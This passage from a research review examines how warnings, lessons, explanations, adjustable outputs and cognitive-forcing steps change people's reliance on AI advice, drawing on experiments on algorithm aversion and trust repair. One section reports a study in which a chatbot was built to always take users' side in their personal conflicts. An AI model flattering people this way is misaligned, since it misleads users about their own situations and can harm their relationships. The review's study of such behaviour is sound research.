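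The benefit was even smaller than the 7-point drop suggests. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong suggestion 69 times but then found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Rejecting a right suggestion guaranteed a mistake, because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options students saw next, to stop them from automatically clicking "no".

This is a clear example of overshoot, but the sample was tiny. Each student saw only four right suggestions, so the gap between the groups is less than one puzzle per student. Puppart and Aru also left out five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds. If they applied no similar rule to the much shorter introduction, they removed the least careful readers from only the lesson group.

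Slowing down might not have solved the problem, because students who took longer over wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over right suggestions rejected more. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both errors, so short lessons don't always overshoot.

Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging prompts, checking a chatbot's answers and asking again when an answer fell short. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot for six science problems, each with a suggested prompt that either included the necessary details or left some out.

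| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted poor prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted good prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Acceptance of good prompts didn't fall significantly, which is encouraging. But the workshop's effect on acceptance wasn't significantly larger for poor prompts than for good ones, and the improvement in discrimination wasn't significant either (a $d'$ of 0.53 compared with 0.28). So these pupils could also have become a little more reluctant to accept prompts in general.

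What pupils did after rejecting a prompt may matter more. Pupils who hadn't attended the workshop got much worse marks when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they used it, but those who had attended didn't. A needless rejection does little harm if the user knows how to get a good answer another way, so a lesson can make an overshoot less harmful without preventing it.

The study has two important limits. Pupils judged prompts, and accepting a prompt isn't the same as accepting advice. Clerc and colleagues also assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop group's final marks were about one point higher on a 20-point scale.

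### Warnings that lower trust but not influence

Some warnings make people think less of a chatbot without making its bad advice less persuasive. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and others saw a version that added that this could harm relationships and well-being.

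Both banners slightly lowered trust and made people less keen to use the chatbot again. The banners didn't reliably change how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

Because the chatbot flattered everyone, this experiment can't show whether the labels would discourage people from taking good advice. But it shows how a warning could lead to disuse without first protecting anyone. The warning would leave people just as easily influenced in each conversation, and some might then avoid the chatbot when it could help them.

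### False alarms and warning fatigue

Even a warning that appears only on doubtful answers can overshoot if it is often mistaken. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector flags 40 of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones (95). About seven in ten warnings are false alarms. These figures are invented, but any imperfect detector has this problem when the assistant is usually right. If only 10 answers were wrong and the detector worked equally well, more than nine in ten warnings would be false.

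Users could respond in different ways:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Reject every flagged answer | They avoid 40 wrong answers and lose 95 right ones |
| Ignore the warnings | They accept the 40 flagged wrong answers |
| Stop using the assistant | They also lose the 855 right answers that had no warning |

Only the first and last are disuse. Ignoring the warnings brings back over-reliance, so a designer shouldn't take fewer reactions to them as a sign that people trust the assistant less. Usage records can help show which has happened. People who accept more and more flagged answers are probably ignoring the warnings, while people who accept fewer unflagged answers have probably come to doubt the assistant itself.

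There is little direct evidence about which of these is more common with AI advice. Bo and colleagues raise the possibility of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore unfounded warnings. They suggest a fixed disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users. Their participants saw the disclaimer only four times, too few to show whether its effect wears off.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports signs that people overlook standard AI disclaimers, but this was an exploratory study of where disclaimers appear and how persuasive cues affect trust, so it offers little evidence about repeated false alarms. Srinivasan and Thomason's constant counter-explanations may have lost their effect because people stopped paying attention to them. There is even less evidence that false alarms eventually lead people to stop using the assistant.

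### The parallel with misinformation warnings

Misinformation researchers have looked for the same kind of overshoot, since a warning about false news could make people doubt true news as well. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts containing fact-checks, tips on spotting fake news or coverage of misinformation, and then rated true and false claims.

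In the United States and Poland, most of these posts lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong weren't significant. Hoes and colleagues also wrote versions meant to avoid this problem, for example by explaining that people see relatively little misinformation, but these did no better. In the United States, where they asked participants again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared.

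Other approaches seem to avoid the overshoot. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants, that used games and videos to prepare people for manipulative content. Participants became better at telling reliable from unreliable news and didn't become more sceptical overall. Researchers still disagree about whether this is true of preventive lessons more generally.

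Study design may cause some of the scepticism. A 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, warns that scepticism can appear when a study contains more false items than true ones. The same could happen with AI advice. In the studies by Bo and colleagues and by Puppart and Aru, the advice was wrong half the time, so participants had good reason to become warier as they went along.

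The parallel is also limited because people start out judging news and AI advice differently. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), which pooled results from 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people could already tell true news from false quite well and leaned slightly towards doubting news. People are often much worse at telling good AI advice from bad, and whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting it depends on the task. News readers can also judge each outlet separately, whereas doubts about one AI answer may affect how someone treats the next answer from the same assistant.

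Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested the parallel more directly by putting a general warning on AI answers. They asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of 18 GPT-3.5 answers, of which six were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information.

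| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in both kinds of fabricated answer and left belief in genuine answers unchanged. This is better evidence against overshoot than Bo and colleagues' result for the disclaimer, because the sample was larger and the warning had a significantly different effect on true and false answers. The warning probably got people to use knowledge they already had, since they could tell the three kinds of answer apart without it.

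The warning may not work as well when errors are harder to spot. Nahar and colleagues deliberately created the fabrications in their study with a 2023 model, and some were as obvious as a white object turning neon green. Participants only rated the answers and chose whether to like, dislike or share them. The warning made them dislike more of the fabrications, but they still liked and shared fabrications about as often as without it.

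## Choosing a cue that raises reliance

A cue that raises reliance often has to win back people who have seen the system make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 people in total, on how seeing an algorithm's results affects people's willingness to use it.

In the first, people played an admissions officer and used students' applications to predict how well the students had done on an MBA course. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group saw how close the model came on 15 students, another made 15 predictions and saw how close their own came, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students, with one choice covering all ten.

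The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task, and 90–97% larger on a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Among people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it perform, although this difference wasn't significant in one experiment.

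Seeing results lowered people's confidence in the model much more than their confidence in themselves:

| Average confidence (1 to 5) | In the model, results not seen | In the model, results seen | In oneself, results not seen | In oneself, results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students (first experiment) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Airline passengers (largest experiment) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

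Part of that loss of confidence was justified. In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could rank only 6. People who had seen its results expected about 15, which was closer to the truth, but they made worse choices.

Even among people who expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would, those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it (55%) than those who hadn't (63%). Most people who were equally confident in the model and themselves chose their own predictions. Telling users that a system is more accurate than they are may therefore not be enough to make them rely on it.

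Participants had an all-or-nothing choice, which is harsher than deciding whether to accept one piece of advice. Dietvorst and colleagues also expected people to keep using an algorithm that was nearly perfect.

### Why trust may fall faster than it rises

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create, partly because people notice bad events more and give them more weight. He called this the asymmetry principle. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found a similar pattern with an automated threat detector, whose failures changed people's trust ratings more than its successes did. But in Ayoub and colleagues' driving experiment, trust ratings adjusted quickly in both directions.

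Avoidance can make a small difference in learning rates much more serious. Let $T$ be a user's estimate of the chance that the system is right. Each success moves the estimate a fraction $a$ of the way towards 1, and each failure moves it a fraction $b$ of the way towards 0:

$$\text{success: } T \to T + a(1-T), \qquad \text{failure: } T \to T - bT$$

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time. The user is right 70% of the time, knows this, and uses the system only while $T$ is above 0.70. $T$ starts at 0.80, and then she sees the system fail once. The learning rates in this example are invented.

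| | Equal rates ($a = b = 0.05$) | Failures weigh more ($a = 0.05$, $b = 0.30$) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the failure | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| What she does next | Keeps using the system | Works alone |
| Successes in a row needed to get back above 0.70 | None | 8 |
| Long-run average trust if she sees every result | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If failures affect her trust more than successes do, she stops using the system after one mistake and sees none of its later successes. Her trust stays at 0.56, and she gets about 20 more answers wrong in every 100 tasks than she would with it.

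Continuing to show her what the system would have answered wouldn't be enough, because at these learning rates her trust would average 0.60 in the long run. People in the 2015 experiments who saw the model's results next to their own had the same kind of evidence, and many still rejected the model.

Someone who trusts a system too much keeps using it, and so has more chances to see it fail. This is a reason to expect lowering trust to be easier than raising it, but only when users can see the failures. A chatbot user who never learns the right answer can stay over-trusting for as long as the user in the example stays under-trusting.

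People's confidence in their own skill also matters. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, some people earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the right answer, while others had stricter payment rules. The easier target made people more confident in their own predictions (3.20 compared with 2.67) but not significantly more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often. A cue meant to raise reliance would not change this confidence if it described only the system. Feedback on users' own errors might lower it, but seeing those errors rarely made people less confident in themselves.

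### When people prefer the algorithm

Many people don't need a cue to rely on algorithmic advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement, and experienced forecasters used the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did.

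These results contradict the 2015 experiments less than the two titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that others have cited the earlier paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when it was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. In those experiments, most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose to use it.

The task also matters. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people were more averse to algorithms on tasks they saw as subjective. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites the same work as showing that people were often indifferent between an AI's advice and a person's, even when told that the AI performed better.

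*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. MIT Sloan reports that people tended to prefer AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task, such as predicting a product's sales, didn't call for personal treatment. Aversion appears if either condition is missing, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. A patient might accept that an AI is very accurate and still reject its advice because she thinks her case is unusual. Explaining how the AI took her circumstances into account might answer that objection, but more accuracy figures wouldn't.

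Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers ($d = -0.21$). If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would fall at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the alternative. They also found that aversion depended strongly on context, was changing quickly and often resulted from how researchers had studied it. Designers therefore can't assume that users in 2026 share the aversion of participants in 2015.

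### Which cues change behaviour

Researchers have tried several ways of making people more willing to use algorithms, but some measured only attitudes:

| Cue | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letting people adjust the output | Choosing the model | Large increase |
| Showing how the model works | Choosing the model | No clear change |
| Showing the model's past results | Choosing the model | Decrease when people saw errors |
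| Saying that colleagues use AI | Regret in an imagined situation | Less regret about using AI |
| Apologising or explaining after a failure | Ratings of trust | Mixed |
| Giving reasons for an answer | Accepting the answer | Increase, often for wrong answers too |

### Letting people adjust the output

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best evidence that a raising cue can change behaviour. Participants were asked to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test and were told that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between using only their own predictions and using the model's, which some participants could adjust within limits.

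| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | n/a | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | n/a | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | n/a |

The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 online. In both, people who could adjust the model's predictions made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

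Letting people adjust the model's prediction by two percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 68%, even though such a small change can hardly fix a prediction that is off by 17.5 percentiles. Those allowed larger changes didn't choose the model significantly more often. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, even if it was small.

In the first experiment, two-thirds of people refused the fixed model, but only about a quarter refused the adjustable one. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can persuade people who reject algorithms to use them. However, these people had only read about the model's average error and hadn't watched it fail, so the first two experiments don't show whether being able to adjust a model persuades people to use it again after they have seen it fail.

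A third experiment comes closer. For their first ten predictions, some of the 818 participants had to accept the model's figures unchanged, while others could adjust them. All participants then learned how far off their predictions had been and chose how to make ten more. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust its figures, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to accept them.

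Being able to adjust the model may have improved people's opinion of it. But those who couldn't adjust it made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own mistakes, which may explain some of the difference.

In the second round, people who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles made smaller errors than people who could adjust them freely. People often make an algorithm's predictions worse when they change them. But if they have information the model lacks, a tight limit could stop them from correcting a serious mistake.

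Letting people make small adjustments to predictions also raises their reliance on predictions from another person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues told people that the predictions came either from an algorithm or from a previous participant, with the same average error. Allowing small adjustments raised the share using the algorithm's predictions from 46% to 69%, and the share using the other person's from 21% to 41%. Control seems to make people more willing to commit to any imperfect source, possibly including one that predicts less accurately than they do.

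#### A test of control and transparency

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a machine-learning model that predicted hourly bike rentals. Half of the 280 participants also saw graphs of how the model used each input, such as temperature and time of day.

When people could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't change them. The graphs made little difference: 63.9% of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't.

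| Average error, in bikes | With graphs | Without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 122 | 137 |
| Changes of up to 50 | 106 | 113 |
| Free use of the predictions | 97 | 103 |

People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors in all three groups, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting an effect this small would take about 1,289 people. These results therefore don't show that transparency has no effect.

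The graphs described the model in general, and people saw them before they knew they would have to choose. An explanation of the specific prediction they were considering might have been more useful. Unlike in the maths-test experiment, people who could use the model freely did at least as well as those with a limit. Designers should therefore test a limit on their own task before imposing one.

### Use in a real workplace

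Office workers rarely have to commit to an algorithm for a whole batch of work. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In January and February 2024, the company randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

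Agents with access had nearly full control over how they used the assistant's suggestions, yet 17.9% never used the assistant. On an average day, agents sent a suggestion unchanged in about 22% of chats and edited one in about 7%. Use rose over the four weeks, mostly because agents sent more suggestions unchanged. This fits the idea that people grow comfortable with a tool by using it, but the experiment can't show how much the freedom to edit contributed, because every agent with access had it.

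A manager who responds to the low figures by encouraging everyone to use the assistant could be making a mistake with the best agents. Access helped agents identify problems 8.2% faster and raised customer ratings slightly on average, and the agents with the lowest earlier ratings improved most. But among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents also used the assistant less and were more sceptical of it.

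Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the top agents' established way of handling several chats at once. Using it made them spend more time away from each chat and reply more slowly. Their reluctance would look like algorithm aversion in the usage records, but they had a good reason for it. The assistant was an early one and all the agents had less than a year's experience, so results could differ with newer tools or more experienced staff.

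### Track records and the ability to learn

A designer could tell people how accurate a system is, but a detailed record would also show its mistakes, and seeing mistakes seems to have discouraged reliance in the 2015 experiments.

An overall accuracy figure may be safer than a list of individual failures, since it gives people nothing vivid to dwell on. But it also leaves out when the system tends to go wrong, which users need to know to decide which answers to reject. A comparison on similar tasks ("on X-rays like this one, the system is right 92% of the time and doctors 85%") keeps some of that information, but the experiments here didn't test such a message.

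Some people avoid algorithms because they think algorithms can't improve. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated the model better at weighing information consistently, but rated people better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce this aversion.

Later work supports this. Kornowicz and colleagues cite studies by Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) and Chacon and colleagues (2025) in which people accepted algorithms more readily when the algorithms were described as learning systems. The label is honest only if the system learns from its mistakes. If it doesn't, users who expect improvement will see the same errors again and may lose more trust than they would have without the label.

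### Saying that other people use it

People often copy their colleagues when they aren't sure what to do. Alexander and colleagues (2018; also cited by Kornowicz and colleagues) found that seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning its accuracy did.

One possible reason is that people expect to regret an unusual choice more if it goes badly. Kornowicz and colleagues tested this by asking 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who gets help with a report from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In the scenario, the people around the employee usually used one or the other, and the client later complained about the report. Participants then rated how much they regretted the choice.

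They regretted using the AI more than asking the analyst, by 1.14 points on a five-point scale when others normally asked the analyst and by about 0.62 points when others normally used AI. Whether the employee had been watching colleagues or a manager made no significant difference. Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu (2022) found a stronger effect, with people preferring the algorithm once it was the normal choice.

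Participants in the consulting study made no choices of their own, so the study shows only that a norm can soften an attitude. Some also said they would blame the analyst for the poor report. Asking a senior colleague can give a worker someone to share the blame with, and a worker who worries about being blamed may avoid even an excellent AI tool. Clear rules about who is responsible for AI-assisted work might help more than a message about how popular it is.

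A norm also gives no information about whether a particular answer is right. Telling a reluctant user that "most of your colleagues use this assistant" could get them to try it, which might be enough to escape the avoidance trap. Repeating that message beside every answer would probably also lead people to accept more wrong answers.

### Apologies and explanations after a failure

When a system has just failed, the people who designed it may want it to apologise. Results from experiments with robots are inconsistent. In 2022, Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude*, reviewed the research on four kinds of message:

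| Message after a failure | Studies where it repaired trust | Studies where it didn't | Studies with mixed or harmful effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Promise to do better | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This count ignores the studies' size and quality, and their tasks ranged from navigation to fetching objects. But the table gives designers little reason to expect any of these messages to work reliably. In one of the two promise studies, a promise repaired trust only when the robot also explained the mistake.

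Esterwood and Robert then ran their own experiment with 100 people, who checked boxes that a robot brought them in a virtual warehouse. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts. After each mistake it apologised, denied responsibility, explained, promised to do better or stayed silent. How well the messages worked depended on people's attitudes to working with robots, so a message that helps one user may do nothing for another. These attitudes mattered especially after the second mistake and for promises.

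How well an explanation restores trust also depends on the reason for the failure. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues simulated a military mission in which a partner led the way and warned of danger. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had deliberately taken a faster, riskier route. Explaining the error restored people's ratings of the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining the choice restored only the ability ratings.

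It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human. That doesn't fully match the idea that people forgive humans more easily than machines, although the task was very different from choosing between forecasts.

Both experiments measured what people thought of the robot, so they don't show whether people used it more afterwards. Trust ratings can correlate only weakly with behaviour, so a designer shouldn't count a better rating as a successful repair.

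It is also unclear whether trust should recover after a mistake. The warehouse robot was right 70% of the time, and an apology did not improve that. If users already trusted it too much, the loss of trust may have been appropriate. An explanation is more useful when it tells people what went wrong and whether it will happen again. If the robot says "I misread the label because it was torn" instead of just "I'm sorry," a worker can check torn labels and rely on the robot for the rest.

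### Reasons that make every answer more convincing

It can be easy to get people to accept more of a language model's answers. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. The fuller advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had a similar effect.

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Srinivasan and Thomason's supporting explanations still improved decisions when people saw them only when their trust was low, but the "AI is thinking" message did not.

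Whether a general increase in acceptance is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right when it disagrees with the user. This can be much lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a user on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In every 100 questions, they disagree on 38. The system is right on 24 of these, or 63%, and the user is right on the other 14.

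If an explanation made the user 10 percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, then in 100 disagreements she would accept about six more right answers and four more wrong ones, a net gain of about two correct answers. A user who was right 80% of the time would gain nothing, and anyone more accurate than that would get fewer answers right. A cue that raises reliance can therefore help beginners but make experts using the same system less accurate.

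To raise reliance only on right answers, a cue must show users different support for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations contradicted themselves. A link to a source lets a doubtful user confirm a correct answer and may help her catch a wrong one, if she opens it and the source addresses her question.

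## What lowering trust costs in satisfaction and continued use

Cues that lower trust often add work or doubt, so a designer may worry that they will drive users away. Researchers can test this by asking people to rate the system, asking whether they would like to use it again, or recording whether they do. These measures can give very different results. An office worker might dislike an assistant's warnings and say she would rather not use it, but still open it every morning because her employer expects her to, while a student might rate the same assistant highly and never use it again.

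### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding steps to an interface that make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

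Three of the designs used cognitive forcing:

- **On demand:** people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. A final design had no AI. Each participant used two designs and rated both on five-point scales.

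| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

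Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter but barely changed accuracy across all the questions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing seems to have prevented nearly as many right answers as it produced, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

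Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Of the ratings, only complexity differed significantly between the forcing designs and the simpler AI designs. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from one another in ratings or over-reliance.

The evidence for this conclusion is mainly correlational. Better performance when the AI was wrong was correlated with lower trust and less desire to use the system. But catching an AI's mistakes is a good reason to trust it less, so this correlation could appear even if the extra steps didn't annoy anyone.

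A clearer cost appeared among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves using a four-question test:

| Advice at once → cognitive forcing | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
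| Trust | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

The half of participants who enjoy thinking more became significantly less trusting of the system and less keen to use it, even though it had helped them avoid mistakes. The other half didn't seem to mind the steps. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, since they may need them more and resent them less. That is worth testing, but a significant drop in one half and no significant drop in the other doesn't prove that the halves differ.

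They also suggest using the steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Srinivasan and Thomason's forced pause, which appeared only when trust was high, was a simple version of this. A lighter step, such as giving only part of an explanation, may also be enough. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that this reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments with 264 and 210 people.

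### Satisfied users who choose worse

Users can also rate a system higher while making worse decisions with it. In 2023 experiments reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others a tool built on the language model GPT-3.5. The first four choices were easy for the model, but the fifth involved a car whose cargo space it tended to get wrong.

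| | Ordinary search | Language-model search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People rated the two tools almost equally reliable, so those who got wrong information probably didn't notice. Of the 51 people who used the language-model tool, 23 asked one question on the last task, got a wrong answer and acted on it.

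Their satisfaction wasn't unreasonable, because they were rating the whole session. They made about 86% of choices correctly, compared with 92% for ordinary search, and finished in half the time. Many shoppers would accept that tradeoff if they knew about it. But these participants didn't know they were less accurate, and a company couldn't learn this from the ratings alone.

A second experiment, with 120 people, tested whether a cue meant to lower trust would make the experience worse. The tool marked doubtful measurements in red, and in one version also marked more certain ones in green.

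| | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice on the hard task | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Rating of the experience | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Rating of reliability | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The marks doubled accuracy on the hard task, mainly because people who saw red marks asked the tool again. None of the drops in ratings was statistically significant, but two came close (p = 0.06). For the version with both colours, the data fit anything from no drop in the experience rating to a drop of about one point, so the experiment can't rule out that this version made the experience worse.

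The marks were also unusually likely to please people, because Spatharioti and colleagues set up the tasks so that the tool was mostly right and confident on the easy choices, and its doubtful figures appeared mainly where it was likely to be wrong. Users of a product with less accurate marks would spend more time checking correct answers. Bo and colleagues' highlighting, which worked less well, did lower ratings.

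Today's search assistants are more accurate than those models and usually link to sources, but satisfaction can still rise as checking falls. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one good answer and two that broke a stated requirement.

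People who answered the questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change. Some of the extra satisfaction was probably deserved, because the answers took their preferences into account. But the questions also seem to have reassured people about requirements the assistant had ignored, since people accepted more faults in the parts of an answer that the questions had touched on than in other parts.

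Blanchard and colleagues conclude that satisfaction isn't an adequate substitute for measuring appropriate reliance. So when ratings fall, a designer has to check whether users are annoyed by a useless interruption or by one that keeps stopping them from making mistakes.

### Whether people keep using the system

None of these experiments followed people after the session to see whether a warning or an extra step made them stop using the system. Participants in the meal experiment said how much they would like to use the system frequently, but only during a paid study of about 15 minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banners slightly reduced people's stated intention to use a flattering chatbot again. Newer work on cognitive forcing has also concentrated on other outcomes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026)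 compared designs for AI-assisted writing by their effects on trust, over-reliance and how critically people felt they were thinking.

This evidence doesn't settle whether lowering trust drives users away. Companies could find out, since they already record who returns. Ni and colleagues tracked the use of Alibaba's assistant for four weeks, but they compared agents with and without the assistant and didn't test the effect of a warning.

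How much a loss of users matters depends on how much the cue helps those who stay. Suppose people get a share $A$ of tasks right alone, $S$ with the system and no cue, and $W$ with the system and the cue. If the cue makes a share $q$ of users go back to working alone, average accuracy still improves as long as

$$q < \frac{W - S}{W - A}$$

In an invented case where people get 70% right alone, 80% with the system and 84% with the system and a warning, the warning is worthwhile unless more than 29% of users stop using the system. In the meal experiment, the corresponding figures for finding the right ingredient were 42%, 56% and 57%, so losing more than about 7% of users would cancel the benefit.

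This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and all users as equally likely to benefit. If wrong advice could injure someone, a designer might accept a larger loss of users. The effect of losing users also depends on which ones leave. Alibaba's best agents served customers slightly worse with the assistant, so a warning that led them to drop it might have improved their work, even though it would have counted as a failure if judged by retention.

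A fair comparison would also include users who leave because nobody warned them. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model's errors made people less willing to choose it. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar with spam filters, where people put up with occasional failures but switch to another service if these become too annoying. A warning might keep some of those users by preparing them for the first mistake, or it might make them leave sooner. An experiment that stopped before the first serious failure would miss the warning's possible benefit.

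### The case for temporary miscalibration

Collins and Juvina (2021) argue in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* that it is sometimes useful to trust a partner more than the evidence justifies, at least for a while. Calibration takes effort, and a partner who never gets a chance can't show that they deserve trust. The discussion so far has instead assumed that trust should always match a system's abilities.

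Their main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain in any one round by betraying the other. Once both are betraying each other, every round gives them more evidence that the other is untrustworthy, so perfectly calibrated players would never stop. Some pairs do stop because one player risks cooperating and the other cooperates in return. In this game, trusting the other player can help make them trustworthy, which later justifies the trust.

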